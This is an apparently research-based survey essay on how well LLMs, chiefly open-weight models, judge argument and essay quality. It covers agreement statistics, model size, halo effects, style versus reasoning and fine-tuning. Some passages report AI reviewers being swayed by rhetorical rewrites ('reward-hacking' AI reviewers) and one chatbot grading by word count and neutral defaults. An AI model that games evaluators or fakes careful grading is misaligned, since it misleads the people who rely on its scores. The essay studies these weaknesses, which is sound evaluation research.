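Adewumi and colleagues call their measure Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected coefficient that can give partial credit for near misses. But one can reproduce every published value by rounding the averages to whole numbers and calculating the share of the six criteria that match the teacher's. DeepSeek matches on focus and references, which gives 0.33, and the four closed models also match on two criteria each. The first student reviewers match on all six and the second on five, which gives the published 1 and 0.83. Llama's 0.17 corresponds to one match. Its average for references, 4.486, would round to 4 and give a second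 match, but it becomes 5 if one rounds it to 4.5 first.

If the team calculated the figures this way, the figures don't show whether any model could tell a good counterargument from a bad one. A program that gave every reply the teacher's rounded average for each criterion would score a perfect 1. The difference between Llama and the other five models also results from how one number was rounded. To measure agreement on the texts, the team would need to compare the 35 individual scores on each criterion.

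The published individual scores are more informative. One reply mentioned studies but cited none. The teacher gave it 1 for references, and DeepSeek gave it 0, which was outside the scale but showed that it had detected the missing citations. Llama gave it 4, and also gave all 35 replies a 5 for content. The prompt partly explains the content scores, because it told the models to check for at least 300 words, while the human raters were asked to judge whether there was enough content for an argument.

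One closed model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, appears to have barely judged the arguments. By its own account, it based content scores on word count, looked for publication years or links as a sign of references, and gave neutral values for most of the rest. Its averages for focus, logic and style were exactly 4, both overall and for each of the two most popular topics. A chatbot that receives 35 files at once may take shortcuts like this, so it is safer to submit each text separately and check that the scores vary.

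### Legal reasoning about human rights cases

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested LLM judges on harder material. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, averaging nearly 5,000 words each, and asked it to reason about whether the state had violated that right. The model received either no guidance on method, the Court's official guide, or an expert's step-by-step instructions.

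Three senior law students then compared its reasoning with the Court's own in 22 cases, as did three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first two are closed. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so V4 Pro is the relevant one here, though it is far too large for a school or small laboratory to run.

All three students and all three models rated the reasoning most thorough with the expert's instructions, less thorough with the official guide, and least thorough with no guidance. The students' average scores for thoroughness were 4.45, 4.22 and 3.95 out of 5, respectively.

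The agreement was much weaker on individual pieces of reasoning. The table compares each model with the average of the three students. Bias is the model's average score minus the students' average score.

| Judge | Thoroughness, Spearman's rho | Thoroughness, bias | Conciseness, Spearman's rho | Conciseness, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.23 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.28 | +0.44 |
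| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.54 |

DeepSeek and Claude ranked the pieces for conciseness about equally well, but their scores were almost a full point apart. The gap hardly matters for comparing prompts or systems as long as the same judge scores all of them, but it would matter a lot if a piece had to score at least 4 to pass.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. Krippendorff's alpha for thoroughness was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the students. I think the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the students' ratings are so unreliable. By the formula above for averaged raters, the average of three people who agree at 0.09 has a reliability of about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two-thirds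 of that maximum, and DeepSeek's 0.24 is half. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that the models are mediocre judges rather than useless ones.

The students' thoroughness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so they weren't careless. But nearly all their scores were 4 or 5, and when texts are this similar in quality, small differences of opinion are enough to change the ranking. The speeches differed more in quality, which made them easier to rank consistently.

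Like the students, the models agreed little on conciseness. Their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11, partly because DeepSeek tended to give higher scores and Claude lower ones, which alpha counts as disagreement.

The models and the students also disagreed about where the reasoning was weakest. The students found the most serious problems in the last step, where the Court decides whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society. In two of the three settings, the models gave their lowest scores to the step before it, on whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. Deciding what is necessary means weighing competing interests, and a model that overlooks problems there could miss the most important flaws in a legal argument.

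### How small can a judge be?

Two wider studies help to show whether the effect of size in the speech results is general. Neither measures argument quality.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open-weight judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges mostly assessed whether answers to questions were correct, but they also scored 1,600 article summaries that human experts had rated. In the Qwen3 family, Spearman's correlation with the experts rose from 0.05 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.22 at 1.7 billion, 0.43 at 4 billion, 0.45 at 8 billion and 0.49 at 14 billion. Most of the gain came by 4 billion parameters, a smaller size than in the speech study. Model family also mattered, since Qwen3-4B did better than the larger Llama-3.1-8B (0.29).

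Ranking well and scoring accurately did not go together here either. Qwen2.5-3B ranked the summaries better than Qwen2.5-1.5B, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.15 respectively, but its scores were typically off by about two points on a five-point scale, compared with about one point for the smaller model.

Models that were good at one kind of judging were not always good at another. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, ranked first of the 16 models at recognising correct answers and at scoring summaries, but ninth at scoring conversations, where its scores were compared with those of two much larger models. A model's rank on a general test for judges is therefore a poor reason to trust it to judge arguments.

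In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2026), Thelwall and Mohammadi asked models to rate the research quality of 2,780 articles in medicine, health and the life sciences. They compared the ratings with two imperfect standards, the average official score of each author's department and Thelwall's own scores. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was too small for the task, the 4-billion version was good enough in most of the six fields, and the 12-billion version worked in all of them. Open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models that reasoned first had no clear advantage and took roughly five to ten times as long.

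Together with the speech results, this suggests that the minimum size for a judge worth trying is somewhere between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and that going beyond about 30 billion improves results little. This minimum depends on the task and will probably fall as small models improve. Ministral-3 8B already grades essays far better than Llama-3.1 8B, which is about the same size.

The models in the journal study were given only titles and abstracts, so the study doesn't really test long texts. Thelwall and Mohammadi chose these partly because earlier work had found similar correlations when models read the full article. If that is right, the full text added little, and the models' ratings may depend mostly on how researchers describe their own work. A model judging long arguments could likewise rely on the opening and the summary and give too little weight to the reasoning between them.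 None of the studies of speeches or essays tested for this, but an easy test would be to damage an argument in the middle of a text and check whether the score falls.

The models scored the articles too high. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rarely gave scores much below 3, even to weak articles, whereas strong models judging debate speeches gave lower scores than people did. The direction of the error changes with the task, so a correction worked out on one kind of text can't be applied to another. Thelwall and Mohammadi recommend using the models to rank articles and ignoring the scores themselves.

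## Can the models tell sound reasoning from persuasive style?

Open-weight models probably can't reliably tell sound reasoning from persuasive style. In one test, open-weight judges almost never picked different winners for logic and for rhetoric, and AI peer reviewers changed their scores when only a paper's wording had changed. Most of the evidence is indirect, though, because few experiments vary an argument's style and its reasoning separately and then ask an open-weight model to score both.

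Few-shot Llama-70B agreed with the crowdworkers to about the same degree on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. It may have judged all three equally well, or it may have based all three scores on one general impression of the argument.

The second explanation fits the numbers well. Gienapp and colleagues found that one weighted sum of the three crowd scores accounts for 73% of their variance, so each dimension correlates with that sum at about √0.73, or 0.85. Suppose a model forms one impression of each argument, and that impression correlates with the sum at 0.55 and with nothing else in the human scores. The model's scores would then correlate with each dimension at about 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.47. Llama-70B's three Pearson correlations were all within 0.01 of 0.47.

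### How to test for a single impression

The most direct test is to correlate a judge's scores across the dimensions and compare those correlations with the ones in human scores. The crowd figures below come from Gienapp and colleagues, and the expert figures come from the Dagstuhl texts.

| Dimensions | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and rhetoric | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Rhetoric and dialectic | 0.61 | 0.75 |
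| Logic and dialectic | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The crowd figures are too low as a benchmark because noise in the labels weakens every correlation. If the published rankings correlate at 0.82 to 0.92 with what a larger crowd would produce, and the noise is independent across dimensions, the noise-free correlation between logic and rhetoric would be between 0.74 and 0.94. The expert figures may be too high, because the same three people scored every dimension and a general impression could have influenced all their scores. A model whose logic and rhetoric scores correlate at 0.85 could therefore be behaving much as people do, but a correlation of 0.99 would suggest that it barely distinguishes the two.

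Researchers could also check whether a model's logic scores match people's logic scores better than they match people's rhetoric scores. If they match both equally well, there was no benefit in asking the model about logic specifically. Ocampo and colleagues have released their models' rankings, so others could do both checks without running a model.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* provides the closest figures for open-weight judges. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 compared 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders and gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. The table covers only the pairs where a model picked the same overall winner in both orders. It shows how often the verdict on each dimension went to the overall winner, to neither argument (a tie, or a winner that changed with the order), or to the overall loser.

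| Judge and dimension | Same argument | Neither | Other argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B, logic | 82.4% | 16.8% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 4B, rhetoric | 93.7% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 4B, dialectic | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, logic | 98.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, rhetoric | 88.7% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, dialectic | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The argument that won on logic could have lost on rhetoric in at most 2% of these pairs. Human scores for logic and rhetoric conflict much more often. If two sets of bell-shaped scores correlate at ρ, the probability that they rank a random pair in opposite orders is arccos(ρ)/π. This probability is 28% for the crowd's correlation of 0.63 and 11% for 0.94, the highest estimate of the correlation with noise removed.

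The comparison is somewhat biased against Gemma, because the arguments were different and the table leaves out pairs with no stable overall winner, where the dimensions may conflict most. But only 11% of the larger model's pairs had no stable overall winner, so nearly all of those would have to contain a conflict to close the gap.

The smaller model's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric, while the larger model's agreed most often with its verdict on logic. Larger models may give reasoning more weight, but the difference could also come from the smaller model's inconsistent verdicts on logic. Most of the mismatches between its overall and logic verdicts came from cases where the winner changed with the order of presentation.

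Correlations between raters' average scores for two qualities are often quoted but are less useful here. Adewumi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.919 between logic and correctness in scores for students' counterarguments. They calculated it from the average scores of nine raters (six models, a teacher and two sets of student reviewers), not from the scores of individual texts. For the six models alone, it is 0.893. These values show that raters who scored logic generously also tended to score correctness generously. The same values could arise even if every rater distinguished logic from correctness perfectly in every text.

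A judge can also fail to separate the dimensions by giving nearly everything the same score. Ajjour and colleagues found that zero-shot Mistral-22B chose the middle label 83% of the time across two rating tasks, one of which used the Dagstuhl experts' ratings.

### Halo effects

Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for a general impression that influences ratings of separate qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly had their judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid it, and cite research going back to 1920 on halo effects in human ratings.

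Students who reason well often write well too, so a high correlation between scores is not enough to show a halo effect. To try to separate a halo effect from real differences in skill, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's quality and each judge's harshness, then checked whether the remaining differences correlated across skills. On 977 Brazilian essays scored for five skills, this leftover correlation was 0.38 for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, but only 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick.

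Trained people may do no better than the models. In a follow-up, models and two human raters scored the same traits of the same English essays. On one set, the median leftover correlation was 0.19 for the models, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On another set, it was 0.37 for the models, against 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved because the measure depends heavily on which raters are included. When he analysed the same people without the models, their leftover correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26.

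He also had six of the cheaper models, including the three open-weight ones, score the Brazilian essays on each skill in a separate request. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This supports Ocampo and colleagues' use of one dimension per prompt. It also suggests that Gemma's verdicts overlapped so much partly because the model gave all four in one answer. But separate prompts can't guarantee separate judgments, since a model may rely on the same surface features whatever the question.

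### Rewriting papers without changing the science

A stronger test changes a text's style but not its substance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* with 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They chose 20 from each of six ranges of human rating, so the sample included weak and strong work.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper along six rhetorical dimensions, once in each direction. For example, one version stated the paper's novelty more assertively and another stated it more cautiously. The other five dimensions were the emphasis on comparisons that favoured the paper's method, the breadth of the claims, the prominence of the list of contributions, the formality of the technical language, and the complexity of the vocabulary and sentences. Both models had instructions to preserve the methods, results and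 scientific meaning.

Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the 2,880 rewritten papers out of 10. The table shows the average change in rating from the original for two of the twelve kinds of rewriting, under the standard reviewing prompt.

| Reviewer | Evidence emphasised (GPT-5.5 rewrite) | Evidence emphasised (Opus rewrite) | Novelty stated cautiously (GPT-5.5 rewrite) | Novelty stated cautiously (Opus rewrite) |
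|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.05 | +0.23 | −0.25 | −0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.36 | +0.53 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.18 | +0.67 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.12 | +0.22 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.31 | −0.04 | −0.47 | −0.50 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash is the most relevant reviewer here because several of the open-weight judges are also Qwen models. But Li and colleagues used it through an online service, so the result is only a rough guide to how a downloaded Qwen model would behave.

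Rewriting a paper in either direction tended to raise low scores and lower high ones, so comparing the two opposite versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original. Qwen scored the version that emphasised the evidence 0.46 points higher than the version that played it down when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, and 0.80 points higher when Opus did. Averaged over all the reviewers and both prompts, the share of ratings of 6 or more, roughly the level for acceptance, differed by 13 percentage points between the two versions.

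More complex vocabulary and sentences barely changed the average rating (by less than 0.02 points). The reviewers responded mostly to how confidently a paper presented its claims and evidence, which is less clearly just a matter of style.

Changes in novelty and evidence framing affected the scores for contribution and soundness, which should depend on substance, more than the score for presentation. Under the standard prompt, changes in Qwen's overall rating of a paper correlated at about 0.74 with changes in its contribution score, 0.48 with changes in soundness and 0.29 with changes in presentation.

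One objection is that a cautious claim is a different claim, so a reviewer may be right to score it differently. This objection is reasonable for contribution scores, since a paper that claims less may offer less, but weak for soundness scores, because the same evidence should support a modest conclusion at least as well as a bold one. A more serious objection is that the rewriters may have accidentally changed some of the science. Automatic checks protected citations, equations and code, but could not confirm that each sentence kept its meaning.

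Li and colleagues also tried a strict prompt, in which they told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it affected the scientific assessment. Average ratings fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to style. The average gap in ratings between emphasised and played-down evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points.

No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether the models were more easily influenced than human reviewers would have been.

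### What happens when a model is rewarded for good arguments

If a judge prefers a certain style, training a model on that judge's decisions should make the preference easier to see. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes such an experiment with the smaller Gemma 4 model. The training material was 156 moral dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then judged its own answers, comparing every pair in both orders. Answers that won more comparisons received a higher reward, so the model learned to write more like them.

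The judge worked through all fifteen quality dimensions, but the reward depended only on its overall verdict, so training did not require it to distinguish logic from rhetoric.

There were good reasons to trust the judge at the start. When it picked the same winner in both presentation orders, it agreed with the crowd's preference 78.5% of the time, nearly as often as the 31-billion-parameter version (80.4%). On the Dagstuhl texts, the larger version had a Kendall's tau of 0.45 to 0.47 with each of the three experts, within the range of the experts' agreement with one another (0.43 to 0.55). That is a strong result for an open-weight judge, but the larger version was not used in the training.

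The reward then favoured a particular way of writing. Of all the features that changed, words such as "must" and "should" had the strongest link with higher rewards, and they became much more common. Sentences became shorter, and the answers used "because", "though" and "even if" less and "thus" more, as the model moved from explaining and qualifying its claims to deriving obligations. The judge also scored longer answers higher, which the experimenters had to cancel out with a length penalty.

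This doesn't prove that the judge's preferences depended only on style. On the model's own answers, its overall preference correlated most strongly with its verdict on dialectic (a rank correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53). The low figure for rhetoric could mean that the judge can separate the dimensions, but it could also be noise, because the eight answers to a prompt were probably close in quality and this judge often reversed its verdict on close pairs when their order changed.

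Training made the model more decisive but did not improve its moral judgments. On ambiguous moral choices, its verdict changed with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When users asked for advice, it accepted their framing slightly more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%) and sided with the person telling the story about as often as before.

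A model can become more consistent without weighing reasons any better, so consistency is a poor sign of quality. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples reduced order-related changes even further, to 2.1%, but raised its acceptance of users' framing to 29%. The training also didn't make the model a more consistent judge of human-written arguments. Its choice of winner changed with the order in 38.5% of those pairs, up from 29.9%.

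Even so, these results concern moral judgments, not the arguments themselves. People didn't rate the trained model's arguments, which may have improved in ways the benchmarks didn't measure. Each version of the training was also run only once, so a change as small as the three-point drop on fables needs to be replicated.

### Planted fallacies

A judge that can separate logic from style should notice when a persuasive text contains a bad inference. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Truth or Sophistry?*, using 1,952 factual questions and ten kinds of fallacy. They first checked that a model knew the answer and kept it when someone asserted a falsehood without argument. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the same falsehood and counted how often the model avoided switching to a wrong answer.

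Larger models avoided the wrong answer more often. On average, Llama 3.1 did so in about 60% of cases at 8 billion parameters, 70% at 70 billion and 77% at 405 billion. On one of the four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided it in 90% of cases, compared with 70% for the largest Llama.

Larger size helped more with some fallacies than with others. Appeals to a supposed authority were much less effective on the larger Llama models. Equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, remained very effective, and the largest Llama resisted it only 29% of the time. Straw man arguments, which distort the claim they attack, also worked well. Both fallacies can read smoothly, and a reader has to compare meanings across sentences to catch them.

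The test may overstate how persuasive the fallacies were, because the arguments also contained invented facts. A model that was persuaded may have been misled by the false evidence rather than the faulty logic. Presenting the same invented facts without the fallacies would have separated the two effects.

In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) compared fallacious arguments with logical ones and reported that the fallacies wrongly convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often. Those models are old and closed. Shen and colleagues also object that the debates concerned questions with no correct answer, such as whether the school day should be longer. A model that changes its answer to such a question may not have made an error.

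A model that resists a fallacy and keeps its correct answer could still give the fallacious argument a high score for logic. In work described by Li and colleagues, Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych came closer to testing how models score flawed texts. They broke the links between results, interpretations and claims in research papers, and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which judges gave equally correct answers lower scores when the answers expressed uncertainty.

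Open-weight models can have difficulty naming a fallacy even when that is their only task. Ajjour and colleagues describe a typical error in which Qwen3-32B's output went through several fallacies, including the correct one (appeal to emotion), without settling on it, and ended partway through discussing an irrelevant one.

### When style should count

People respond to style too, and the taxonomy includes style as a legitimate part of argument quality. Rhetorical quality covers clarity, tone and emotional appeal, so a judge of rhetoric should consider them. Clear writing can also help in judging logic, because a judge has to understand a reason to assess it. But a judge is wrong to give the same reasoning a higher score for logic because it sounds more confident or takes more words.

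Human labels may also reflect confusion between reasoning and style. For example, text length was about as strongly linked to the crowdworkers' scores for logic as to their scores for rhetoric. The crowdworkers' instructions did include examples meant to prevent this confusion. The example of poor rhetoric was full of spelling mistakes, while the example of poor logic was fluent but never defined "sanctity of life", the idea it depended on.

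A direct test would use four versions of each argument: sound and plain, sound and polished, flawed and plain, and flawed and polished. Polishing would have to preserve the claims and their stated certainty, and adding a flaw would have to preserve the length and tone. Models and people would then score the logic and rhetoric of each version separately. Dividing the effect of polish on the logic score by the effect of the flaw would show how much style distorts a judge's view of reasoning. A ratio near 0 would mean that the judge separates style from reasoning, and a ratio of 1 would mean that polish raises the logic score as much as the flaw lowers it. Comparing the ratios for models and people would show whether the fault originated in the model or came from human judgments.

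## Do training, richer prompts or pooled judges improve agreement?

Training on human ratings can make a small open-weight model agree much more closely with people, but it doesn't always work. In the clearest case, training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rank correlation with crowdworkers from 0.32 to 0.57 on topics absent from its training data. Using simulated experts raised the correlation by about 0.03. Averaging repeated answers has helped only slightly, and there is little direct evidence that voting across models or showing each pair in both orders helps.

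### Training on human ratings

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on solved examples of a particular task. The studies below mostly use a version that takes less compute, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, tested prompted and fine-tuned models on two sets of short arguments from IBM. The larger set has about 30,000 arguments, and ten crowdworkers said whether they would recommend each one to others. The smaller set has 5,300, with 15 to 17 workers for each. An argument's score, from 0 to 1, combines these yes-or-no answers. The table shows Spearman's rho between each judge's scores and the human scores.

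| Judge | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted without examples | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted without examples | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to score arguments | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to score through pairwise comparisons | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to score as four simulated experts | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model improved agreement with humans more than switching to an untrained model almost nine times the size. Comparing arguments in pairs helped the trained model slightly, but far less than it helped Shibata and Miyamura's untrained essay judge.

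The test topics did not appear in the training data, so these models had not just learned which claims people like on a given topic. When Jin and colleagues let the same topics appear in both the training and test data, the trained scorer's correlation on the larger set rose only from 0.57 to 0.60. The scorer also needed few labels, still reaching 0.55 with a tenth of the training topics, or about five.

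The correlation is much lower among good arguments. About 64% of the test arguments in the larger set had human scores of 0.75 or more, and within that group even the version with simulated experts reached a correlation of only about 0.35. Much of that version's success therefore comes from distinguishing good arguments from poor ones.

A trained judge also learns the standard of the people who labelled its training examples. If crowdworkers recommend long arguments, or ones they already agree with, training rewards the model for doing the same. Jin and colleagues tested their models on ratings from the same labelling projects that supplied the training data, so their results don't show whether training would improve agreement with teachers or debate judges. The students and experts who rated the Dagstuhl texts agreed so little that a model trained to match one group could easily agree poorly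 with the other.

Training on expert ratings seems to help less. In tests by Ajjour and colleagues, it raised the best F1 score among open-weight models on the Dagstuhl ratings only from 0.50 to 0.56.

### Two attempts with student essays

Results on student essays were contradictory. *Argument Mining in Education*, by Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, used essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Expert raters had labelled each part of an essay, such as a claim or a piece of evidence, as ineffective, adequate or effective. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,353 essays and tested it on 419 others.

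Macro F1 for quality rose from 0.44 with prompting to 0.51 after training, but accuracy rose only from 54% to 56%. Always answering "adequate" would have been right at least as often, judging by the published counts. Cohen's kappa, calculated from those counts, is about 0.23 for the trained model. It rises to about 0.38 if near misses get partial credit, because the model confused "ineffective" with "effective" in only 2% of cases.

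Some of the improvement may come from the format. The prompted model rated one part of an essay per request, while the trained model labelled the whole essay in one pass.

A second study, *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, February 2026), found instead that training tended to make quality ratings worse. The best small judge was an untrained Gemma 2 9B with three examples in its prompt, which had an F1 of 0.45. The paper describes this as 81% above its baseline, an older trained model, but that baseline's F1 was only 0.25, about what a program would get by always answering "adequate".

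Favero and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The second round of training ran for roughly 100 to 400 steps, compared with 540 to 840 for the earlier quality judges. At eight essays per step, even 400 steps would not have covered all the training essays once. Several of the trained models, including Llama, also repeatedly failed to give usable answers when they had to rate quality alone. The second study's results may therefore reflect poor training settings more than the limits of training.

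The human quality labels are probably part of the problem too. In the first study, the same kind of training raised Llama's F1 for identifying the type of each essay part from 0.40 to 0.78. The model could therefore learn from these essays, but quality was much harder to learn than type. Favero and colleagues suspect that the human quality ratings were inconsistent.

### Training on many argumentation tasks

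In *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the need for new labels by training one model on many argumentation tasks at once. They used Gemma-2-9B, which they had first taught to follow general instructions. They wrote instructions for 105 tasks from 30 datasets and held back 21 for testing. An open-weight model, Llama-3-70B, then generated 52,445 more tasks for training. In a manual check of 200 of these, 62.5% had fully correct answers.

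On new classification tasks, average F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Google's standard instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B already scored 0.62, so the gain over that model is small.

The model did badly on tasks that required a rating. Stahl and colleagues divided each model's average error by the error from always predicting the mean, so a value above 1 is worse than that baseline. Training lowered the model's value from 2.1 to 1.9, which is still worse than the 1.4 from random guessing. None of the language models they tested got below 1, and the researchers advise against using such models for rating tasks.

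One of the new tasks was to rate the arguments in IBM's larger set. ArgInstruct's average error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for a model trained specifically on that set. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B had an error of 0.17 on the same set with four examples and no further training. Broad training in argumentation was therefore a poor substitute for labels on the task itself. However, these errors don't measure how well ArgInstruct ranks arguments.

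### Examples in the prompt

Adding solved examples to the prompt can bring a model's scores closer to human scores while making its ranking worse. On IBM's larger set, four examples halved Llama-3.1-70B's average error, from 0.34 to 0.17, but its rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Most arguments in that set have high human scores, so the examples probably led the model to score in that range without helping it rank the arguments.

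The 8-billion-parameter version improved on both measures there, and its correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.36. On the smaller set, including four examples in the prompt lowered the correlation for both model sizes. This fits the mixed results for few-shot prompts in the twelve-model study.

### Simulated experts

In Jin and colleagues' framework, Llama-3.1-8B first generates descriptions of four people who might judge an argument, each with a point of view. It then responds as each person in turn, giving the argument a whole-number score from 0 to 9 and then listing its strengths and weaknesses. A small added network turns each whole number into a decimal, and the final score is the average of the four decimals.

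The model learned this routine from personas and analyses that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the training arguments. Llama-3.1-70B worked equally well, so a laboratory could build the whole system from open-weight models.

One test argument holds that people have a right to choose what they put in their bodies, and that outlawing marijuana violates it. Its human score was 0.755. The simulated experts responded as follows:

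| Simulated expert | First score | Refined score | A strength listed | A weakness listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal scholar | 8 | 0.804 | It appeals to personal autonomy | It ignores the state's interest in public health |
| Public health expert | 7 | 0.753 | It respects individual choice | It leaves out addiction and mental health |
| Sociologist | 8 | 0.782 | It fits modern values of personal freedom | It overlooks the effects on vulnerable groups |
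| Economist | 7 | 0.712 | Legal sales would bring in tax revenue | It leaves out the costs of wider drug use |

The average is 0.763, which is 0.007 from the human score. This is far closer than usual, since the average error on that set was 0.12.

The economist credits the argument with a point about tax revenue, which is a reason to legalise cannabis but isn't in the argument. The model assessed the policy when it should have assessed the case someone had made for it.

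The strengths and weaknesses Llama lists can't explain its scores either, because it generates the score first and nothing it generates afterwards can influence that score. A student who received this feedback should treat it as comments on the argument, not as the reasons for the mark. Putting the analysis first slightly lowered the rank correlation, from 0.600 to 0.597.

Jin and colleagues removed or changed each part of the system to see how much it contributed:

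| Version | Rho, larger set | Rho, smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.600 | 0.521 |
| No personas | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| The same fixed personas for every argument | 0.591 | 0.521 |
| Personas without a stated point of view | 0.596 | 0.513 |
| Free analysis in place of strengths and weaknesses | 0.588 | 0.510 |
| No whole-number score before the decimal | 0.596 | 0.520 |
| Personas and judgments in a single step | 0.579 | 0.498 |
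| One set of added weights for both stages | 0.590 | 0.498 |

Having several personas matters more than tailoring them to the argument. Using fixed personas saves a step and lowers agreement by 0.009 on the larger set and not at all on the smaller one. Even removing personas entirely lowers agreement by only about 0.02, much less than the 0.25 gained by training an ordinary scorer on the larger set.

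Jin and colleagues tested the personas only in trained models, so these results don't show that asking an untrained model to play four experts would help. The personas also may not represent real differences between people. IBM's data contain no information about the raters' backgrounds, so every persona learned from the same overall score. In one test, two personas looked only for strengths and two only for weaknesses. The gap between the higher score from the first pair and the lower score from the second averaged just 0.05. Similar scores from the personas are therefore not evidence that real people would agree.

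On the larger set, the persona system was also worse than an older and much smaller model at putting the strongest arguments in the top five. It scored 0.94 on a measure that rewards this, and the older model scored 0.98. An argument search engine that shows only a few results might do better with the older model.

### Why pooling helps only with independent mistakes

Suppose each judge picks the better of two arguments 70% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote gets steadily more accurate as the panel grows, because most of the judges are unlikely to be wrong at once.

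Now suppose the judges share a bias, such as one toward long texts, that makes them all choose wrongly on 20% of pairs. On the other 80%, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 70% (0.8 × 0.875), but voting can't correct the shared mistakes, so the panel's accuracy can't exceed 80%.

| Judges voting | Correct, independent mistakes | Correct, shared weakness |
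|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

With three judges, the two cases look almost the same. A researcher who sees a small panel do better than its members might therefore add more judges when there is little left to gain.

### Asking the same model again

Averaging repeated answers from one model removes only the randomness in its output. Jin and colleagues tested this with a version of their judge without personas. Averaging four sampled answers gave a rank correlation of 0.583 on the larger set, compared with 0.578 for a single answer. Using four personas gave 0.600 with a similar number of judgments. If the version without personas also gave its score before its analysis, the analysis could not have affected the score, and the four scores could differ only through random sampling of the number itself, which would limit the benefit of averaging.

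*Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025) offers indirect evidence that randomness explains only a small part of the disagreement between models and humans. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, rated 2,184 arguments from question-and-answer sessions in which managers at Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft discussed company results. The models rated each argument's strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity three times, and the researchers compared the average with human labels.

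The table shows the results of lowering the temperature to reduce randomness. Agreement between runs is measured with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, and averaged over the four qualities.

| Judge | Temperature | Agreement between runs | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 | 0.46 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.7 | 0.74 | 61% |
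| Gemma 2 27B | 0.3 | 0.88 | 61% |

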